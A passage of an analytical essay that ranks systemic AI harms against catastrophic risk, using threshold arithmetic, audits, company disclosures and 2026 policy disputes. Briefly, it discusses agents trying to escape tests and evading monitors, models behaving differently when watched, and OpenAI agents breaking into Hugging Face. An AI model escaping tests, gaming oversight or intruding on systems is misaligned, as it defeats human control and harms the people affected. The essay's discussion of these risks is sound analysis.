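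A government that lists chronic and acute risks separately could also easily miss how they interact. The UK government accepts that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, and McFadden writes that years of underinvestment in public services and a failure to address inequality made COVID-19 worse. He had a political interest in blaming earlier governments, but he describes the same mechanism as Kasirzadeh, in which slow damage makes a later shock harder to survive.

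### Rare hazards with and without a record

Asteroid impacts are a rare hazard, and governments lowered the estimated risk cheaply. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. NASA announced in 2011 that it had done so, after spending roughly $4 million a year. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century but 1 in 120,000 in the next one. The estimate for the next century is lower because the survey showed that the asteroids astronomers had found weren't on course to hit Earth. The survey cost so little that Congress could justify it without ranking asteroids above heart disease.

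Astronomers also had records of smaller impacts before the survey began, just as planners have the history of earlier pandemics and chemical engineers have records of leaks and explosions. Even so, Jonkman and colleagues report that analysts' estimates for the same industrial site could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on their models and judgement. The Dutch government responded by requiring everyone to use a single model, which made permit decisions consistent but didn't make the estimates more accurate.

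Nuclear regulators faced a problem more like AI's in 1975, when no large commercial reactor had yet suffered a core meltdown. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that year estimated the chance of one at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It combined the probabilities of the steps that could lead to a meltdown, such as the failure of a pump or valve. By the end of 2011, five reactors had suffered severe core damage in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation, or about 1 in 2,900. The actual rate was about seven times the estimate, although the count includes a reactor of a Soviet design that the study didn't cover.

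Researchers could break down a loss of control over AI in the same way and measure, for instance, how often agents try to escape from tests and how often monitors catch them. An estimate wrong by a factor of seven would still be much better than the present range. But a capable agent, unlike a pump, might behave differently when inspectors are watching, so a low failure rate in tests would be weaker evidence of safety.

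The UK government's doubts about estimating probabilities for chronic risks also apply to AI's effects on jobs and on the power of large companies. An official who shares those doubts can't rank these harms above a loss of control merely because nobody knows how likely that loss is.

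## Which harms can be reduced and which are neglected

An official who can't estimate how likely each harm is can still ask which ones money would reduce. People who put systemic harms first often say present harms are easier to fix because they are visible and we already have laws and agencies to deal with them. If they are right, the threshold probability rises, and systemic harms come first even when catastrophe is fairly likely.

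### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charities often compare problems by their *importance*, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the good that one more dollar or year of work would do. Since that is hard to estimate directly, it splits the figure into parts. As *Against neglectedness* sets them out, they are

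- importance: good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability: share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $100 million doubles a $100 million budget but adds only 1% to a $10 billion one. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests judging tractability by asking what doubling the resources would achieve. Doubling them might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, but only 1% from a hard one.

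The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that smaller increases work in proportion.

| Invented figures | Systemic harms | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Present spending per year | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Share of the harm that doubling it removes | 10% | 1% |
| Increase from an extra $100 million | 1% | 20% |
| Share of the harm that the $100 million removes | 0.1% | 0.2% |

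In this example, systemic harms are ten times as tractable, but the extra money removes twice as large a share of the catastrophic risk as of the systemic harms, because so little is already spent on preventing catastrophe. If systemic harms are as bad as 10 million deaths and catastrophe means extinction, the probability of catastrophe above which preventing it takes priority falls from 0.125% to about 0.06%. If both problems already received $500 million, that threshold would rise to 1.25%.

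The threshold formula uses the share of each harm that a given sum removes, so it already accounts for neglectedness. Ranking a harm higher because a given sum removes a larger share of it, and higher still because few people work on it, counts the same advantage twice. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. A problem can also be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it.

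### An audit that reduced a measured harm

*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, probably documents the best example of a present harm that can be reduced. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

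| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies the first audit had left out, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. This suggests that the three companies improved because the audit named them, and not just because the technology was improving everywhere. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers five companies, but the timing of the releases fits this explanation.

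The audits measured errors on official portraits, not harm to anyone. A program that recognises everyone's face equally well may also be more useful to a government that wants to watch everyone. Still, the errors were a real defect, and a cheap study led companies to correct most of them within about a year.

It's less clear that this supports ranking systemic harms first. The fault lay in particular products, each with one owner who could retrain the model, and anyone could repeat the test to check the result. Nobody can correct harm to the labour market by updating a product.

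### How slowly systemic harms have yielded

Reducing the harm from market power can take years, even when the government wins in court. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly, and in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The government had a strong case, a century-old law and specialised staff, but it took nearly five years to get a remedy, which was milder than it wanted.

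Newspapers have fared worse. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, according to researchers at Northwestern University. Public subsidies and charitable grants have kept some newsrooms open, but they haven't reversed the decline.

Poverty is a more encouraging case, up to a point. On the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits, 5.2% of American children were poor in 2021, when families received pandemic payments and a larger child tax credit. The extra help ended, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. The government knew how to reduce child poverty quickly, but supporters of the policy couldn't keep it in place. Whether inequality is tractable therefore depends on who is trying to reduce it. A finance ministry backed by a majority in parliament can do so within a year, while a charity with $10 million can only campaign for the ministry to act.

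Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their Delphi panel about tractability. The nearest evidence is the panel's comparison of business as usual with pragmatic efforts to reduce each risk. The experts expected those efforts to lower the average severity rating of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so they apparently saw no tenfold gap in tractability. They also expected the efforts to cut the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by nearly half, to 9%, and from centralised power by about two-fifths.

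Saeri and colleagues caution that a large drop may mean that a risk is tractable, that efforts to reduce it are already under way, or only that a higher estimate had more room to drop. The experts also had no budget in mind, and each could imagine different policies. But the figures do not support the claim that catastrophic risks are much harder to reduce.

A few companies build the most capable models, so a safeguard at one of them can reduce several dangers at once. Saeri and colleagues give the example of protecting a model from theft, which makes it harder to use for cyberattacks or weapons. But these companies are racing one another, and one that slows down to add safeguards falls behind while everyone shares the benefit. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers' safety teams cannot address inequality and centralised power, and they call for competition policy and labour protections.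 One of their experts described the dynamics of centralised power as "self-reinforcing" and "difficult to reverse".

### Defences against rare events

Some defences against catastrophe have improved measurably. Companies that sell custom DNA can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones. In an exercise that MIT scientists described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The programs' makers then developed a patch that caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

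Software patching is another measurable defence. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, for about $150 per task on average. But a repair protects only people who install it, and attackers can use similar tools to find flaws first.

These tests measure how well a defence works, not how much it reduces the overall risk. A 97% detection rate doesn't mean that the risk of an engineered pandemic has fallen by 97%, since an attacker could go to a supplier that doesn't screen or use an organism that needs no ordered DNA. Counting catastrophes wouldn't show whether the risk has fallen either, because there are too few of them.

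Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a programme halves it. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 0.99^20, or about 82%, without the programme and 0.995^20, or about 90%, with it. Because 20 years without a catastrophe is likely either way, it provides almost no evidence about whether the programme worked. A catastrophe-free record would have to last about 595 years to be 20 times as likely with the programme as without it, because (0.995/0.99)^595 ≈ 20.

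The auditors of face-analysis programs could see the effect of their work within about a year. People who work to prevent catastrophe may never find out whether they did as much good or none at all. The chance to learn from results is a reason to prefer the audit, but it shouldn't lead us to overestimate the audit's expected benefit. Tests of screening and patching narrow this gap in feedback by giving quick results on single steps towards a catastrophe.

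### Which risks companies acknowledge

Researchers have better evidence about neglect than about tractability. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge the 24 risks that the Delphi panel rated. It covers the 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900, using 539 documents that include an annual report from each company. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people checked the results.

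Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41%. Only 3% of the 100 largest mentioned inequality and unemployment, and 2% mentioned misalignment. The table compares companies' answers with the risks that the Delphi experts most often put among their three greatest concerns.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
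|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 35% |
| Centralised power | 23.5% | 0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | 12% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% | 0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 4% |

Companies neglect risks on both sides of the ranking. They mostly mention risks that could cost them money, such as a discrimination lawsuit or a hacked database, and rarely those that would harm everyone else. Of the 13 general-purpose model developers among the 100 largest companies, eleven acknowledge discrimination and two acknowledge misalignment. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it.

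This is evidence about public statements, which may differ from what companies do or spend. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which often talk about catastrophe, because neither was listed on a stock exchange. A supermarket's silence about centralised power is weak evidence that the problem is neglected, since supermarkets aren't expected to solve it.

Even so, reporting can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. A similar rule would suit discrimination or security flaws, which a company can measure in its own products, but would be harder to write for lost trust.

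### How a risk drops off the list

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they watch for, but these also leave risks out. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a paper published by Future of Being Human and written by Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, compares frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta between 2023 and 2026. Maynard identifies four factors that determine whether a company includes a risk in its own list: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much of a competitive disadvantage addressing it would create.

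Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company dropped it because the new version covered only severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI then handled persuasion through usage rules, without published thresholds. In May 2026 it returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but the law had changed.

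Maynard's paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft produced with an Anthropic model, which is awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies he compares. But the dated documents are public, so readers can check the history. His severity filter also explains well why systemic harms are left out. If a framework counts only harms above a high severity threshold, a small loss of trust in every country will never qualify, however large the total.

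The European code that brought manipulation back also has a short list of specified systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but inequality, job losses and concentrated power aren't on the list. Of the four listed risks, only manipulation is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a systemic harm.

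### Whether laws cover only the worst cases

AI laws in general cover more than worst cases. Critics' complaint that new laws deal with nothing else is largely true of those aimed at the biggest developers, such as California's SB 53. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which passed. The bills' subjects include deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI. Senator Markey's office's *AI Accountability Agenda* lists federal proposals on workers, children, civil rights, health care and data centres, though proposing a law is much easier than passing one.

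The number of bills suggests that legislators aren't neglecting present harms in general, though they may be neglecting particular ones. A state might pass ten narrow laws on deepfakes and none on market power. Bill counts also can't show which harms receive serious enforcement.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. Most concerned engineering and security problems. The review therefore gives no reason to think that extinction has taken over the field, but it isn't evidence that anyone was working on inequality either. It also leaves out work that AI companies never sent to a journal.

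### Experiments on the distraction claim

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read none. All participants then rated the different dangers.

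The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

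At least for individual readers, this is evidence against Mollick's prediction that alarm about extinction will leave no room for other worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also reports, based partly on a test of messages on 1,063 people, that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs.

But people can rate every danger highly at once, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether such stories affect political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, where critics think most of the distraction happens.

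The evidence about lawmakers is thin. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in a US Senate subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. That supports the worry that companies influence which dangers senators hear about, but it doesn't show that discussion of extinction displaced discussion of other dangers.

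In 2024 members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on severe AI harms, partly because it did little about present harms such as workplace displacement. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this "bad-faith whataboutism", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The Nation (2024) compared the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't deal with floods, and noted that California had introduced more than 50 other AI bills that year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, though he gave other reasons, and SB 53 followed a year later.

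A better test of the distraction claim would count committee hearings, agency staff and research grants for each harm before and after the warnings of September 2026.

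## Harms done by the remedies

Efforts to prevent a catastrophe can do harm beyond taking up attention. Some people who put systemic harms first accept that an AI catastrophe would be terrible, but object that the strongest measures against one would concentrate power, restrict freedom or create new dangers. Similarly, a town could remove the danger of an exploding fuel tanker by banning lorries, but its shops would soon be empty. In their view, a risk's rank should depend partly on the harm done by fighting it.

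The threshold formula compares only how much harm a sum of money would remove, so it leaves out the harm done by the remedy itself. A law that costs a government almost nothing can still do a great deal of damage.

### The case against nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* means policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licensing requirements for building or distributing models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters argue that a government can monitor five developers but not 5,000.

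Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce such limits. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to replace, yet controlling them has still taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep a capability out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, then online access to capable ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries.

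They also expect nonproliferation to leave fewer firms in the market, each with more power. Only those firms' researchers would have the deep access that some safety research needs. A single leaked model, or a single discovery that made training much cheaper, could defeat nonproliferation. Products built on the same few models would share those models' weaknesses.

The objections about enforcement and competition can both hold, because a licence could bind honest start-ups while criminals ignored it. The enforcement argument is weaker against short delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and a few months might be enough to repair a hospital's software. They object to relying on the delay as the main defence.

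### When a measure is extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how "extraordinary" a government intervention is by three features. It may be precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It may restrict people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose product someone else misuses. Or it may bypass normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the better the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.

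Kapoor and Narayanan support the test with examples of past mistakes. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption rules, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that history includes contrary cases, such as terrorists' use of dynamite, which led to wider FBI surveillance that Americans accepted.

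Derek Thompson is more willing to accept extraordinary measures. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praises the normal-technology essay and agrees that new technologies, like coal mining, often go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. But he asks what follows if the essay is wrong, and remarks that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this can justify keeping some products off the market.

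If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, waiting for demonstrated harm before acting is a poor rule. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson doesn't say which restrictions he wants, and that people who can't say where they would stop will probably keep asking for more. It is fair to ask for clear limits, but that isn't a reason to reject a restriction that has them.

Their test also fits some dangers better than others. An older article in Lawfare points out that the American aviation regulator must approve a new aircraft before it flies. Few people would call that rule extraordinary, even though it restricts manufacturers before any crash, partly because a manufacturer is responsible for its own faulty aircraft. Similarly, the complaint about burdening innocent companies is strong when criminals misuse a model but much weaker when a company loses control of one. Two months after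 the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Restricting OpenAI's tests after that would have addressed a demonstrated harm and burdened the company that caused it.

### State control in 2026

Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department, since renamed the Department of War, barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After talks failed, it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws on 3 March, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026). The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and can use it to stop military contractors from using a supplier's products.

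Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California called it "illegal and baseless" under one of the laws and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

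The case shows how a government might use a broad security power over AI companies, though it isn't a direct harm of nonproliferation, because the government wasn't trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, one of the uses Anthropic refused, as a systemic risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who drafted much of the administration's AI plan, told Mounk that American agencies can often legally buy and analyse data about citizens, and that the cost of human analysts used to limit this. AI could make that cost almost zero. A government that also decided which companies could release models would have even more leverage over a company that refused to help.

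A case closer to nonproliferation began on 12 June, when the US government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for every customer, and it complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government reportedly acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first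 major use of export law against AI models rather than chips. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government.

The order may have given Anthropic time to fix a real weakness. But defenders also used Mythos 5, and about 100 organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure lost access to it for about two weeks. This kind of side effect follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Nobody has shown how many attacks the order prevented, or how many flaws stayed open because of it, so it's unclear from this case whether the restriction was worthwhile.

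The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that the president can withdraw a model without meeting any set threshold, publishing reasons or allowing an appeal. It quotes Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, as saying the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Anthropic's lawsuits over the designation suggest companies aren't always helpless, but an order issued without stated reasons is much harder to contest.

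A government could restrict models with less discretion. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the bill as lax, partly because AI companies might pay the evaluators. It may also be hard to show that a loss of control is imminent before it is too late to stop.

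The table applies Kapoor and Narayanan's test to these three measures.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people who did no harm? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Yes | Yes | Courts disagree |
| June export order | Yes | Yes, including every customer | Largely, since it gave no detailed reasons |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, but only for imminent risks | Depends on whether the danger is misuse or loss of control | No, a court decides |

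Emergency powers could go further than any of these. In another article, the Cato Institute worries that alarm about AI will make such powers seem normal before any emergency happens. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the laws often define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event. A governor who declares one may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, courts, voters and legislatures limited these powers only after governors had used them. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

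Cato wants states to limit emergency powers over AI now. Independent experts would have to confirm the danger, and an emergency declaration would lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature approved it. Cato gives no example of a governor using emergency powers against AI, so its concern is still a prediction. But the proposal has little downside, and legislators could support it however likely they think a catastrophe is.

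### Agreements to slow down

Companies could also slow AI development themselves, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. American competition law makes this difficult because it forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as such an agreement (Holland & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

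Critics see the exemption as a way to protect the largest companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would stifle new competitors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

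Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, says genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. He is probably right about much of it, since in 2014 the authorities said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates, the kind a slowdown would need.

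Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, wants the government to regulate AI companies instead of letting them coordinate. She proposes mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Mandatory testing could slow every developer without a deal between rivals, which would avoid much of the danger of a cartel. Someone who fears catastrophe would see break-ups as riskier. They would reduce each company's power, but they might leave more developers racing one another.

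### Resilience and open models

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to nonproliferation is *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Group of policies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | Support for the free press and fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government |
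| Defences useful whatever AI becomes | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, helping defenders adopt AI |
| Defences that suit normal AI | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one |

The first three groups make up their "no regret" policies. The group that protects society's foundations includes remedies for systemic harms, so a government can also pursue some of those remedies to prepare for a catastrophe. People who expect transformative AI soon can also support much of this. *Radical Optionality*, for instance, assumes a real possibility of such AI within ten years and argues for keeping options open and building governments' capacity to respond.

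Resilience restricts companies less, but governments may be less likely to carry it out. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is why American governments have done so little of it. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may find it satisfying to see the burden fall on the companies that created the risk.

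The remaining remedies promote open models and have a more serious side effect. Open models give customers an alternative to the largest companies and let independent researchers study AI's risks. But nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so a terrorist could keep using it after its developer discovered that it gave dangerous help. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments that promote open models to be ready to change course. If concentrated power counts against licensing, misuse should also count against open models.

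### A sum for licensing

Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction would kill 8 billion people and that a lasting concentration of economic power would be as bad as 10 million deaths. Suppose also that a licensing law would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points but raise the chance of such a concentration by 5 percentage points.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost of concentrated power, in deaths | Net effect |
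|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 | 0.05 × 10 million = 500,000 | 300,000 saved |
| 0.005 points | 0.00005 × 8 billion = 400,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 lost |

The law breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.00625 percentage points. For open models the trade-off is reversed. If promoting them made concentrated power 5 points less likely but extinction 0.01 points more likely, it would prevent harm equivalent to 500,000 deaths but add 800,000 expected deaths.

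The sum uses only changes in probability, but the result still depends on how likely extinction is, because a law can't remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction is below 0.00625%, this law does more harm than good even if it removes the whole danger. If the law removes a tenth of the danger, the chance has to be above 0.0625% for it to be worthwhile, and if it removes a hundredth, the chance has to be above 0.625%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, so they could disagree about whether a law that removes a hundredth of the danger is worthwhile, even if they agreed about everything else.

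The 5 points are no better supported. The American cases show that governments can abuse power over AI companies, but we can't use them to estimate how much a particular licensing law would increase the chance of abuse or monopoly.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation makes catastrophe more likely in the long run, because governments that rely on it neglect other defences. If so, licensing would increase both systemic harms and the risk of catastrophe, and we could reject it without estimating the probability of either. However, this depends on governments treating licences as a substitute for resilience. A government could require licences and also pay for better hospital security. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

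Even when the calculation comes out against licensing, it doesn't show that extinction matters less than concentrated power. In both rows of the table, extinction is 800 times as bad. Suppose that better screening of DNA orders also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, without making any company more powerful. It would save an expected 400,000 lives and could easily be worth doing. The harm done by one remedy is therefore a reason to rank a risk lower only if no less harmful remedy exists. Someone who ranks inequality above extinction because licensing is harmful would have to show that every useful defence against extinction does similar harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience largely because they think it doesn't do such harm.

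## How the speed of AI progress changes the ranking

Whether societies have time to build resilience depends on how quickly AI improves and spreads. The slow adoption by organisations expected under the normal-technology view would delay only some of the harms in the ranking.

### Harms that wait for adoption

| Harm | Who has to adopt AI before the harm becomes large |
|---|---|
| Job losses | Many employers |
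| Monoculture | Many employers, banks or public offices, all relying on a few models |
| Lasting monopoly in AI | Many business customers |
| Mass surveillance or a coup | One government or a few plotters |
| Misuse | The attacker |
| Loss of control | The AI company itself |

Before a firm can replace its clerks with AI, somebody has to build a suitable product, and the firm has to reorganise its work and satisfy regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan predict slow effects on the labour market because of these delays. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker skips this process, so their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

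Slow adoption could even make misuse worse. A criminal can use a new model to look for flaws in a hospital's software on the day the model comes out, while the hospital has to buy tools, then test and install repairs. The evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more is mixed. Automated systems repaired most of the flaws they found in DARPA's contest, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves now call cyberoffence an urgent concern.

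Loss of control could also happen with little adoption of AI. AI Futures Project argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly slow them down.

The group also thinks people adopt AI faster than their organisations do, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both views can be right, since a doctor can use a chatbot to check a treatment plan without the hospital replacing the doctor.

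### A sum with two speeds

*Takeoff* is the speed at which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would make loss of control more likely, because companies would have less time to test safeguards and might hand over more work to systems they don't understand. It would also worsen systemic harms, because workers would have less time to retrain and one company's lead could become too large for rivals to close.

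Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe killing 800 million people has a 10% chance if takeoff is fast and a 0.1% chance if it is slow. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 20% likely should put the overall chance at

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%.

The threshold probability for a catastrophe of this size was 1.25%, assuming equal tractability and systemic harms as bad as 10 million deaths. The ranking therefore fails, even though this person thinks slow progress is four times as likely as fast progress. It holds only if they put the probability of fast progress below about 12%, since 0.116 × 10% + 0.884 × 0.1% ≈ 1.25%.

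But if fast takeoff also makes systemic harms five times as bad, their expected loss rises to the equivalent of 0.2 × 50 million + 0.8 × 10 million = 18 million deaths. The threshold rises in proportion, to 2.25%, and systemic harms narrowly come first again. The table shows how the threshold changes under different assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe if fast | Chance if slow | Systemic harms if fast | Systemic harms come first if belief in fast takeoff is below |
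|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | Same as if slow | 12% |
| 10% | 0.1% | Five times as bad | 23% |
| 3% | 0.1% | Same as if slow | 40% |
| 5% | 1% | Same as if slow | 6% |

The probabilities in the last row are the median estimates to 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Here the panel's rapid scenario counts as fast takeoff, and anything between rapid and slow is ignored. On those figures, someone has to be about 94% sure of slow progress to keep the ranking.

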